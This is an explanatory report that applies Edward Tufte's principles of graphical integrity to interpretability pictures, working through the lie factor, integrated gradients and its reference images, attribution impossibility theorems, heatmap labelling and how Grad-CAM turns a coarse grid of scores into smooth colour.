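# Tufte's principles of graphical integrity applied to saliency maps and feature visualisations

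## Tufte's rules and the two kinds of picture

Saliency maps and feature visualisations are pictures from interpretability, the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how artificial neural networks arrive at their outputs. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of one input, usually a photograph, for its influence on the network's output. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image optimised to make one chosen part of a network respond strongly. Both appear in research papers as evidence, and developers also show saliency maps to doctors alongside a network's diagnosis.

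*The Visual Display of Quantitative Information* (1983, second edition 2001), by the American political scientist and statistician Edward Tufte, sets out the best-known rules for making honest statistical charts. Tufte defines a graphic as free of distortion when its visual representation of the data agrees with the numerical one. Checking a graphic therefore means comparing a picture with a set of numbers, and most of his advice is about making the two agree.

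### The six principles

Tufte's chapter on graphical integrity ends with six principles, which he draws from charts in newspapers, company reports and government publications. All the examples here are his, though one comes from a later chapter.

1. The size of a mark on the page should be directly proportional to the number it stands for. The company Day Mines started the bars in its 1974 annual report at about minus $4,200,000, which disguised a loss in 1970.
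2. Labels should be clear and thorough, and on the graphic itself. A 1994 chart in the *New England Journal of Medicine* showed the results of heart-valve surgery as ranks of pyramids, and one of its variables had neither label nor scale.
3. A graphic should show variation in the data, not variation in the design. A National Science Foundation chart counted Nobel prizes by decade and then gave the last four years the same width as a decade, so American science appeared to collapse.
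4. Charts of money over time should nearly always use deflated, standardised units. A newspaper chart showed New York State's budget soaring up to 1976, when real spending per head had been roughly flat since 1970.
5. A graphic should not depict more dimensions than the data have. A 1979 chart drew the price of oil as barrels, and a price rise of 454 percent became a rise of 27,000 percent in barrel volume.
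6. Graphics must not quote data out of context. Traffic deaths in Connecticut fell after a police crackdown on speeding in 1956, but a chart with only the before and after figures hides the fact that deaths fell in neighbouring states too.

The fourth and sixth principles differ a little from the others because they concern which numbers to draw. A chart can break them even when every mark on it is exactly proportional to its number. Better numbers were still available in both examples: a price index for the budget, and the neighbouring states' records for the traffic deaths.

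### The lie factor

For breaches of proportionality Tufte has a measure, the lie factor:

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{\text{size of effect shown in graphic}}{\text{size of effect in data}}$$

An accurate graphic scores 1, and he counts anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion. His worked example is a *New York Times* chart from August 1978 of the fuel economy that the US government would require of new cars. The standard was to rise from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985. The newspaper drew each year's standard as a line across a road in perspective. The line for 1978 was 0.6 inches long and the line for 1985 was 5.3 inches long. The change in the data was

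$$\frac{27.5 - 18.0}{18.0} = 53\%$$

and the change on the page was

$$\frac{5.3 - 0.6}{0.6} = 783\%$$

which gives a lie factor of 783/53, or 14.8. The newspaper had printed the correct mileages beside the lines. Tufte does not accept that as a defence, since honesty in one part of a graphic is no excuse for a fifteenfold exaggeration in another.

The lie factor is calculated from measured sizes on the page and doesn't account for how readers perceive them. Tufte had looked at experiments on perception and found them discouraging. People's estimates of a circle's area grow roughly as the true area raised to the power 0.8, give or take 0.3, so a circle of four times the area might look anything from twice to about four and a half times as big. He settled for graphics that are consistent on the page and give the reader a fair chance. People can therefore still misread a chart with a lie factor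 of 1.

### Data-ink, chartjunk and the case for decoration

Data-ink is the ink in a graphic that can't be erased without losing data. The data-ink ratio is data-ink divided by all the ink in the graphic, and Tufte wants designers to maximise it "within reason". His example of a ratio of zero is a scatterplot of voter registration whose third publisher retraced the grid but left out the points. Tufte also counts repetition against a chart, such as a shaded bar with its value printed on top, which shows the same height six times. He thinks the rule gives sensible advice for perhaps two-thirds of statistical graphics.

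Chartjunk is his word for the marks that carry no data. He singles out hatching that shimmers, heavy grids, and "ducks", graphics in which decoration has taken over the whole structure. (The name comes from a duck-shaped shop in Flanders, New York.)

Experiments have given less support to this part of his case. In *Useful Junk* (2010), Bateman, Mandryk and colleagues showed 20 people a mix of charts by the designer Nigel Holmes, who builds his data into cartoons, and plain redrawings of the same data. Each person saw only one version of each chart. People described the subject, categories and trend equally well from both kinds, but they were more likely to see a message in the cartoons. One of these plots campaign spending as the teeth of a monster, which makes Holmes's disapproval obvious. Ten of the participants came back two to three weeks later, not expecting a memory test, and recalled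 the subject, categories and trend better for the cartoon charts.

The long-term result is based on ten people, whose answers the experimenter scored by hand. Stasko's lecture slides, *Tufte's Design Principles* (2015), add that the data were very simple and the plain charts very plain. *Data Visualization Practitioners' Perspectives on Chartjunk* (2020) notes that other researchers have had concerns about the method.

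Later experiments tested narrower questions. The most useful here is *ISOTYPE Visualization* (Haroz, Kosara and Franconeri, 2015), which separates pictures that represent data from pictures that sit behind it. Twenty-two students saw a chart of three values for a second and a half and then had to recall the values. Drawing the values with pictograms instead of plain shapes made no difference to their errors, but placing an irrelevant picture behind an ordinary bar chart raised errors by 45 percent over the average of the other chart types. Pictures also did worse than words as axis labels. These results are fairly close to what Tufte would have predicted, except that pictures are harmless when they replace the bars.

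Memorability is an odd way to judge charts in any case. Borkin and her colleagues (2013) found that colour and recognisable objects made charts more memorable. *Chart Junk*, an article on design critic Stephen Few's site Perceptual Edge, objected that viewers had seen each chart for one second, which tests very little beyond whether a chart catches the eye.

For the pictures in this report, trust matters more than recall. In *Visualizing Trust*, Song, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked people online how credible they found the message of various bar charts. Hand-drawn lettering and cartoon-style bars lowered the ratings, and colour raised them compared with greyscale. Saliency maps are usually shown as heatmaps, which add a layer of colour over a photograph. The bar chart result may not apply to heatmaps, but it suggests that colour can make a picture more credible without adding any data.

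### What a network computes

An image classifier is a program that gives an image a score for each label on a fixed list. VGG-16, a classifier often used in interpretability work, has 1,000 labels, including greyhound, soup bowl and eel. The program receives the image as a long list of numbers, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the right label usually gets the highest score.

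The people who built the network can inspect every step of this arithmetic, but they generally cannot say why it classified a particular photograph as a greyhound. They have its millions of weights, but they cannot describe the mechanism (the internal computation that causes the output) well enough to predict what would happen if they intervened on it.

A unit is any part of the network whose response can be expressed as a single number, called its activation. A unit can be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image), or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons).

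A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the change in the greyhound score when that number is raised by a tiny amount, divided by the size of the increase. Software computes the whole list in one backward sweep through the layers, a procedure called backpropagation, so it does not need to change the inputs one at a time.

### What a saliency map is supposed to show

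One of the earliest saliency maps is simply a drawing of that list of slopes. Christoph Molnar, in *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning, traces it to a 2014 paper by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman. Write $S_c(\mathbf{x})$ for the score that the network gives to class $c$ on an image $\mathbf{x}$. The plain gradient map for a particular image $\mathbf{x}_0$ is

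$$E(\mathbf{x}_0) = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|_{\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{x}_0}$$

A positive entry means that slightly increasing that input number would raise the score, a negative entry means that it would lower the score, and the magnitude gives the strength of the effect. The method relies on the fact that a complicated function looks straight close to a single point. Near $\mathbf{x}_0$ the score is approximately $\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x} + b$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the gradient, and the weights in this linear formula show how much each input counts.

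The slopes in a saliency map show only how the output responds to small changes near the current input. Suppose a unit adds two inputs together but its output stops rising once the sum reaches 1, and suppose both inputs are at 1. A small change to either input has no effect on the output, so both slopes are zero and the map leaves both inputs dark. Yet setting both to zero would reduce the output to zero. Molnar describes this as the saturation problem. The slopes are correct, but most people who look at a saliency map want to know what the output depended on.

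Someone then has to turn the attributions, the signed numbers the method computed, into colours. The person drawing a plain gradient map must make three choices that the formula doesn't determine: whether to keep the signs or show only magnitudes, how to merge the three slopes of each colour pixel into one, and which number gets the brightest colour.

A researcher who publishes a saliency map is claiming at least that the bright regions mattered to the network's output for that image. Dozens of methods compute these maps differently, and some measure the change from a reference image instead of a local slope, but the claim is always about location. If the map is bright over a dog's head, the network may have used the ears, the texture of the fur or the outline against the background, and the map would look the same in each case.

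### What a feature visualisation is supposed to show

A feature visualisation is about a unit and needs no photograph. The researcher picks the unit, and a program adjusts an image's pixels until the unit's activation is very high. The program usually also applies a regulariser, a constraint that pushes the image towards looking natural. If the image fills with something like dog snouts, the researcher presents it as a picture of what the unit detects.

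A feature visualisation is awkward to treat as a chart. In a bar chart or a heatmap each mark encodes a number, so one can check the mark against the number. The colours in a feature visualisation encode nothing, and the only relevant number is the activation that the whole image produces when given to the network as input. The lie factor cannot be calculated, because there is no effect in the data to divide by. The data-ink principle is slightly easier to apply, since one could in principle alter part of the image and see whether the activation drops, which is a sort of erasing. But even a perfect score on that test would not support the researcher's main claim, because the image is one extreme case constructed for the purpose and the claim is about how the unit behaves on ordinary photographs.

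### From the network to the viewer's conclusion

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) explicitly brought Tufte's ideas into this field. It treats a heatmap as one step in a process. The network produces a prediction, an attribution method turns the prediction into numbers, software draws the numbers, and a person interprets the drawing and makes a decision.

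Tufte's proportionality principle applies almost word for word to the drawing step, where a feature with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is hard to achieve exactly because people do not perceive brightness linearly, a problem Tufte had noted with circles. They also want positive and negative attributions in different colours, since a map that omits the signs can look much the same for two very different networks. For small data sets, Tufte recommends printing a table instead. This works for a network that processes text, where a number can go beside each word, but not for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about a million attributions.

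According to Sundararajan and colleagues, a person may find a heatmap hard to understand for at least three reasons: the model may reason differently from a person, the attribution method may misstate what the model does, or the picture may misstate the attributions. A doctor checking a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease might see that the heatmap is dark over an obvious haemorrhage, and the dark patch would look the same in all three cases. The network may have reached its diagnosis from something else, in which case the heatmap is right and the doctor has learned something about the network. The haemorrhage may have driven the score, but the method failed to credit it. Or the method may have credited it, but the colour scale made it too dim to see, as happened with lesions in one of the group's own retinal examples.

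Only the last of these is display distortion, the mismatch that Tufte's lie factor measures. The second is a failure of faithfulness, meaning that the numbers do not match what the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues deliberately set it aside; they take the attributions as given and try to improve the drawing. Their list does not separate out a further problem, which is that a viewer can correctly read an accurate picture of faithful numbers and still infer too much from it. For example, the viewer might conclude that a network whose heatmap covers the lesion must be assessing lesions as a doctor would.

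Cleaning up a saliency map can make it more misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that people may start to ignore a cluttered heatmap, but that adjusting it to favour features people already consider important invites confirmation bias. A network might well rely on a texture that looks like noise to a person. Tufte could tell designers to erase whatever was not data because he knew what the data were, but someone who removes speckle from a saliency map usually does not know whether it is data.

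Tufte takes that knowledge for granted throughout. The fuel-economy chart was drawn from a published table, so anyone could look up 18 and 27.5. A saliency map is also drawn from a table of numbers, but the method that produced them may be wrong, and another method will give different numbers. Molnar ran several methods on a photograph of a dog sitting behind a book. VGG-16 had labelled the dog a greyhound with a probability of 35 percent. The plain gradient map highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, a coarser method that also uses gradients, highlighted only the area of the book. Molnar thinks the Grad-CAM result makes no sense, but he points out that there is no ground truth to check it against, since nobody knows what the network used. A feature visualisation is not drawn from a table at all. The nine cases are about what happens to Tufte's rules, and to the people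 who rely on the pictures, when there is no trusted table to check the picture against.

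## Integrated gradients: drawing the scores and choosing the reference image

Of the saliency methods, integrated gradients comes closest to supplying a table to check a picture against. Its scores for an image always add up to the change in the network's output between that image and a reference image, usually solid black, so anyone can check the total. It is much harder to say how the total should be divided among the pixels. Drawing the result is also much harder, because the scores are so uneven that a map in exact proportion leaves most of them invisible.

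### From black to the photograph

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed the method to get round the saturation problem. They measure the slopes all the way along a path from the reference image to the photograph. Write $F$ for the output, $\mathbf{x}$ for the photograph and $\mathbf{x}'$ for the reference. The score of input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(\mathbf{x}) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

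With a black reference, the image inside the brackets is the photograph with its brightness scaled by $\alpha$, from black at $\alpha = 0$ to full brightness at $\alpha = 1$. Software produces a series of these images, runs backpropagation on each, averages the slopes for input $i$ and multiplies the average by the change in that input from the reference to the photograph. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan found that 20 to 300 images were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent.

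In the earlier saturation example, the plain gradient gave zero to two inputs of 1 because their sum was past the unit's ceiling of 1. Along the path from zero, both inputs equal $\alpha$ and their sum is $2\alpha$, so the slope for each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and each input changes by 1, so each scores 0.5, and the two scores add up to the unit's full output of 1.

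The scores add up in general because of the chain rule. As $\alpha$ rises, every input moves at once, input $i$ at a rate of $x_i - x'_i$, so the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\mathbf{x}' + \alpha(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}')) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $F(\mathbf{x}) - F(\mathbf{x}')$ and the right side into the sum of the scores. This property, called completeness, also provides a check on the arithmetic, because the software needs more steps if the sum differs from the total.

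Scores can add up to the correct total and still divide it in different ways. For example, brightening the left half of the photograph before the right half would give the same total but generally different individual scores. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan defend the straight path as the simplest one, and prove that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Other reasonable methods can still give different scores. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs go from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. A method that switches the inputs on one at a time, and averages over both orders, gives them half each. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

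Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued from axioms because every experimental test they could think of failed to separate a fault in the network from a fault in the saliency method. Their case for integrated gradients is therefore based on the properties that scores ought to have, not on comparing any particular map with a known right answer.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted a classifier's output as a photograph brightened from black. The output for the correct label climbed while the picture was still dark and then flattened, so much of the score came from slopes at very dim versions of the photograph, which are unlike the images the network was trained on.

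### A proportional map that hides the boat

Two years after integrated gradients appeared, Sundararajan and colleagues tested Tufte's proportionality principle on its maps. They started with a photograph that the classifier GoogleNet had labelled "fireboat", and drew each positive score as a pixel with brightness proportional to the score. The highest-scoring pixel got a brightness of 255, the top of the usual scale.

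The map shows the water jets on the left of the picture but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looks much the same as a drawing of only the 500 strongest pixels, which account for 7.7 percent of the attribution. Results were similar across 63 images and three saliency methods, where about 150,000 pixels in a million had to be visible to cover 80 percent of the attribution. A few pixels have very high scores, but most of the total comes from the many pixels with low scores.

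In the fireboat map, the highest-scoring positive pixels that together cover 75 percent of the attribution differ in score by a factor of up to about 25. The weakest of them gets a brightness of about 10 out of 255, which is indistinguishable from black. Sundararajan and colleagues fixed this by clipping, which lowers every score above a threshold to that threshold. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the ratio between the strongest and weakest of these pixels falls from 25 to 5, and the weakest rises to a brightness of about 50, which is dim but visible.

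The lie factor for this pair is easy to work out. In the data, the stronger pixel exceeds the weaker by $(25-1)/1 = 24$ times the weaker pixel's score. In the clipped drawing the excess is $(5-1)/1 = 4$ times, so

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{4}{24} \approx 0.17$$

Tufte counted a lie factor below 0.95 as substantial distortion. The proportional map has a lie factor of 1 for this pair and every other pair, but it hides most of the data. The clipped map's lie factor depends on which pixels one compares. It is 1 for two pixels below the threshold, which keep their proportion, and 0 for two unequal pixels above it, which look identical. A threshold at the 99th percentile leaves about 10,000 pixels above it in a million-pixel image.

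The lie factor works for the fuel-economy chart because every line in that chart is visible, but it doesn't account for marks too faint to see. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore added a requirement called coverage, that a large share of the important features should be visible, and they acknowledge that clipping gives up some graphical integrity to achieve it. This seems a good trade for the fireboat. A statistician with data this skewed would often use a logarithmic scale, which also breaks proportionality, but would print the scale along the axis. A heatmap laid over a photograph usually has no axis, so a viewer can't tell that the top of the range has been compressed.

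In the fireboat map, negative scores always sat beside positive ones. Sundararajan and colleagues say this is probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. They recommend showing experts both signs at first and dropping the negative scores if they are redundant. In the 2017 paper, a map of a diseased retina had negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around them, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan took this as a sign that the network focuses on the boundaries of lesions. But if edges of all kinds produce paired signs, this pattern may reflect how the network handles edges in general.

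### Which drawing ophthalmologists preferred

The group then tried its redrawings on five ophthalmologists, with two judging each image. They first graded a retinal photograph for diabetic eye disease, then saw two heatmaps side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment. Both heatmaps came from the same scores, so only the drawing differed.

In the first comparison, which used 87 images, the doctors preferred the proportional map to a clipped one by about 2 to 1. The proportional map more often missed important features, while the clipped map more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The clipping was harsher than in the fireboat example. It lowered scores above the 95th percentile to that value and set those below the 30th to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that these settings were probably too aggressive, so the result is weak evidence about the milder clipping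 that improved the fireboat map.

The second comparison used 51 images and replaced the heatmap with outlines. To make these, software fills small holes in the highlighted areas, removes stray specks, ranks the remaining patches by total score and draws a border around the top few. The doctors preferred outlines to the clipped map, again by about 2 to 1, although the outlines missed more features. In 31 of the 36 judgements that went against the outlines, the doctor cited a missed feature. Outlines lose proportionality, since a pixel is either inside the border or outside it, but they leave the photograph underneath clear, which doctors presumably value.

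Nobody compared outlines with the proportional map directly, because the doctors had no time for a third round. The error bars were also calculated as if every judgement were independent, although five people made all of them.

A bigger limitation is that the doctors were reporting a preference. Sundararajan and colleagues used preference because they had no ground truth, and acknowledge that the better experiment would measure how accurately doctors diagnose using each drawing. Preference can also be misleading. One clipped map highlighted a notch in the retinal image that has nothing to do with the disease. The group suspected that certain makes of camera had taken more of the images of diseased eyes, and that the network had therefore learned to use the notch. A doctor would reasonably call that highlight irrelevant, but it may be the most useful part of the map for the developers.

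### The reference image changes the numbers

Clipping and outlining rearrange a fixed set of scores. The choice of reference image changes the scores themselves, and a linear model is enough to show how much. Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The slope for pixel $i$ is then its weight $w_i$ everywhere on the path, and the formula reduces to

$$\text{IG}_i = w_i\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

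If black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel scores $w_i(0-0) = 0$ against a black reference and $w_i(0-1) = -w_i$ against a white one.

In a model with two pixels, the choice of reference image can completely reverse the map. Suppose the output is $3 + 2x_A - 3x_B$, so that it rises as A gets brighter or B gets darker. For an image where A is white (1) and B is black (0), the output is 5.

| | Black reference | White reference |
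|---|---|---|
| Score of pixel A | 2 | 0 |
| Score of pixel B | 0 | 3 |
| Sum of scores | 2 | 3 |
| Change in output | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

The map shows only pixel A when the reference image is black and only pixel B when it is white. Both columns pass the completeness check. The maps differ because one scores the change in output from a black image to the picture, and the other scores the change from a white image. No approximation or hidden layer contributes to the difference.

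Sundararajan, Taly and Yan chose a black reference image because it contains no objects and because the network's score for any label on it is close to zero. They noted that an image of random noise also contains no objects, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. This preference about appearance affects which numbers the picture shows.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee saw the effect of the black reference in a photograph of a killer whale, where the map left the black parts of the whale dark. They compare this with a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but a patient with that reading would get a score of zero for it if the reference were also zero. Any single colour has the same defect, so they tried several other references:

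- The maximum-distance image moves every pixel to whichever end of its range is farther away. No pixel can match it by accident, but it carries a great deal of information about the photograph and hardly represents absence.
- A blurred copy is closer to what people mean by missing detail. It favours fine texture, because a pixel in a smooth area barely differs from its blurred version.
- Random noise, either on its own or added to the photograph, has no favoured colour. Some pixels will match it by luck, so one has to average over many samples.
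- Other photographs from the training set give realistic values for a missing pixel. This also needs averaging, and the sum takes longer to settle.

One study compared reference images by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how fast the network's output fell. Training photographs and uniform noise did better than most other references. The blurred reference also did well, especially when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. This suggests that the test, which needs its own definition of a missing pixel, may favour a reference that uses the same one. The study did not name a best reference.

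They also advise against choosing the reference image by eye. They trained a network on handwritten digits after altering the top left corner of each image so that its brightness indicated the digit. The network relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, traced the digit and looked like the better explanation.

Their own maps show absolute values, capped at the 99th percentile. This is a problem for the comparison because a pixel whose score changed from positive to negative between two references could look exactly the same in both maps.

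### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no choice of reference makes the scores reliable for one common use, predicting how the output would change if a feature changed a little. People use the scores this way when they conclude that raising a positively scored feature would raise the output, or that changing a feature with a score of zero would not affect it. In one study of cancer trials, for instance, analysts took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

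The theorem covers any method that is both complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole output. Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature to many combinations of the others.

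The first assumption is that the feature can vary around its present value and that the reference lies at least partly outside that range. A black reference meets this assumption for every pixel that isn't nearly black, and a pixel that is exactly black scores zero under integrated gradients whatever the network does. The second assumption is that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the present value with a different, fairly simple behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption.

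The core of the proof uses a single feature, for which completeness forces the score to equal the output at the input minus the output at the reference. Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and two networks both output 0.8 at the input and 0.3 at the reference. Both give the feature a score of 0.5. The first network's output rises steadily through 1, while the second's peaks at 0.9 and is falling by the time the feature reaches 1. Raising the feature slightly would therefore raise the first output and lower the second, even though the scores are identical. Linearity extends the construction to inputs with many features, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that infinitely many such pairs exist.

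They state the result in the language of medical tests. Someone uses the scores to decide between two hypotheses about the network, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, and both are for the worst case over all networks in the class. Under the two assumptions,

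$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A person who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$, which is exactly the limit. This is what "no better than random guessing" means here. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the scores will do better than this, but training may still tend to produce networks for which they are a decent guide.

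Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of small images. They tested directly which way the output moved when a feature changed, and whether it moved much at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance at predicting the results in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but all five methods were near chance on the images.

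The image result is weaker than it sounds, because the experiments sampled ten pixels per image and changed them one at a time, while most people use heatmaps to look at regions. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the image experiments did not test groups.

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they do not meet its second assumption. In the two-pixel model above, a reader who knows the reference can divide each score by $x_i - x'_i$ to recover the weight, except where the pixel equals the reference and the score is zero. The theorem also does not apply to plain gradients if the change in question is small enough, so for that one question they are more reliable than integrated gradients, which was meant to improve on them.

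### Ways round the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. To find out whether a classifier depends on a watermark in an X-ray, one can change the watermark many times and run the network on each version. For a watermark of ten pixels, and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90 percent of the time with no false alarms. Integrated gradients needs at most a few hundred runs. The number of runs for direct testing also grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is better for checking a specific suspicion than for a general search.

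Later work has mostly accepted the negative result and asked what would have to change. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the task. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what its prediction already reveals. Even the plain gradient is uninformative in this sense when the model could be any differentiable function, because the slope at one point does not limit predictions elsewhere. It becomes informative if we also know that the function's slopes and curvature are small. Their proofs are for tabular data. If something similar holds for images, a heatmap should come with a statement of how smooth the network is, which published heatmaps seldom include.

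A second approach is to score groups of pixels together. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that separate pixel scores cannot describe some very simple functions. One example is a function that multiplies two pixels, each either 0 or 1. Adding either pixel to a black image changes nothing, so each should score 0, but adding both raises the output to 1, which is not the sum of their scores. A single score for the pair describes the function perfectly. *Sum-of-Parts* therefore rebuilds the classifier so that it makes a separate prediction from each of up to 20 groups of image patches and outputs a weighted sum of them. The displayed weights are then part of the calculation, which is a big improvement on a score computed afterwards. However, how the network gets from a group of patches to that group's prediction is no clearer than before.

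Some newer methods don't meet the theorem's conditions. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, proves that its method is neither complete nor linear. The method only compares scores with one another, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Falling outside the theorem doesn't establish that the scores are right, and it makes them harder to draw. Tufte's proportionality principle needs numbers with a meaningful zero, which these scores lack. Scores of 1 and 2 mean the same as 101 and 102, so it makes no sense to draw one mark twice as bright as the other.

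*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof about feature rankings. Suppose two features carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring pixels often do, and two equally good networks rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each network must put a different feature first each time, so it cannot stay the same across retraining. Averaging over many trained networks makes the ranking stable but leaves the order of the two features undecided. A difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels may therefore be an accident of training, even in a map that is faithful to the network.

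### Labelling a heatmap

The maker of a heatmap should at least state the reference, path and clipping threshold it depends on. Tufte's second principle is to label the graphic itself thoroughly, and Sundararajan and colleagues adapted it to heatmaps. They recommend printing the name of the class, the network's score for it and whether the colours distinguish positive from negative. One of their examples, a picture of an indigo bunting, also includes the drawing settings.

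Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a longer version, a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attributions. The first five specify what the numbers are:

1. the network and the exact output under study
2. what counts as a feature, and how the author turned the scores into a picture, including any clipping, smoothing or removal of signs
3. the reference image or set of images
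4. how the method represents a missing feature
5. the path and the number of steps

The other five cover the method's mathematical properties, its approximation error, its result on a randomisation test, a measure of its faithfulness or stability, and the known ways it fails. Different reference images answer different questions, so Sarpong and Commey sensibly count dependence on the reference as a fault only when an author fails to state the reference or presents the map as the only correct one.

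The checklist is a proposal, and no journal or conference has to follow it. Elsewhere, the survey credits Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee with finding that two references can give most features opposite signs, which their article does not report. The survey's example entry for integrated gradients also doesn't quite follow the checklist. It gives the network, the blurred reference, the 200 steps and an integration error below 1 percent, but under the second item it gives only "pixel-level attribution", so a reader could recompute every score and still not know how to draw the map.

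Giving these details only in a methods section also falls short of what Tufte asked for, since a doctor looking at a heatmap on a screen does not have the paper open. A usable label can be short, such as this one for the fireboat: GoogleNet, score for "fireboat", integrated gradients from black, positive pixels only, clipped at the 99th percentile.

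## Grad-CAM: coarse scores drawn as smooth colour

Integrated gradients gives every pixel its own score, and all those scores are hard to fit into one picture. Grad-CAM computes only a few dozen scores for a whole photograph, and software interpolates between them to draw a smooth heatmap, so much of what a viewer sees is interpolated.

### From 49 numbers to 50,176 pixels

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed the method for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The last convolutional layer still has a rough layout of the photograph. It divides the image into a grid, and each channel has one activation per cell. To explain the score $S_c$ for class $c$, the software goes through six steps:

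1. Run backpropagation from the score to the last convolutional layer, which gives a gradient for every channel in every cell.
2. Average each channel's gradients over the grid. The average is the channel's weight.
3. In each cell, multiply every channel's activation by its weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative sums with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph, blending neighbouring cells into one another.
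6. Rescale the values, turn them into colours and lay them over the photograph.

Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ for the number of cells. The first four steps are then

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where their activations are 4 and 2 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A cell where they are 1 and 6 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, which step 4 turns into 0.

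ResNet-50, a common image classifier, halves the width and height of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph five times by its last convolutional layer, which leaves a 7 by 7 grid. The finished heatmap has 50,176 pixels but is computed from only 49 values, one for each block of 1,024 pixels.

For this network the 49 values are quite respectable. ResNet-50 gets its class score by averaging each channel over the grid, multiplying each average by a weight $w_k^c$, and adding up the results with a constant $b_c$. Raising a channel slightly in one cell raises its average by a 49th as much, so the gradient is $w_k^c/49$ in every cell. The sums from step 3 therefore add up to the class score, apart from the constant:

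$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \frac{w_k^c}{49}\,A^k_{ij} = S_c - b_c$$

This resembles the completeness of integrated gradients, except that it divides the score among cells of the last layer rather than among pixels. By that layer, a cell's activations can depend on almost any part of the photograph, so the information behind a bright cell may have come from outside the block of pixels under it.

Step 5 hides how coarse the grid is. If two neighbouring cells have values of 0.2 and 0.8, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.5, although the network computed no value for that spot. A viewer may see the colour curve along a dog's back, but any curve finer than the grid comes from the blending. This is design variation in Tufte's sense, and drawing 49 flat squares would avoid it. Selvaraju and colleagues thought that even VGG-16's 14 by 14 grid was probably too coarse to pick out the thin frames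 of bicycles.

### The missing negatives

The sum no longer holds after step 4. A dark cell may have had no effect on the score or may have lowered it a great deal, and the reader can't tell which from the picture. A Grad-CAM map omits negative contributions altogether, whereas the Day Mines bars disguised a loss.

Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. They also had a practical reason to drop them. In one of their tests, software draws a box around the largest bright patch and compares it with a box that people drew around the object. The error rate, which also counts wrong labels, was 59.65 percent with step 4 and 74.98 percent without it. Dropping the negatives therefore made the maps much better at finding objects, which is different from reporting what the network computed.

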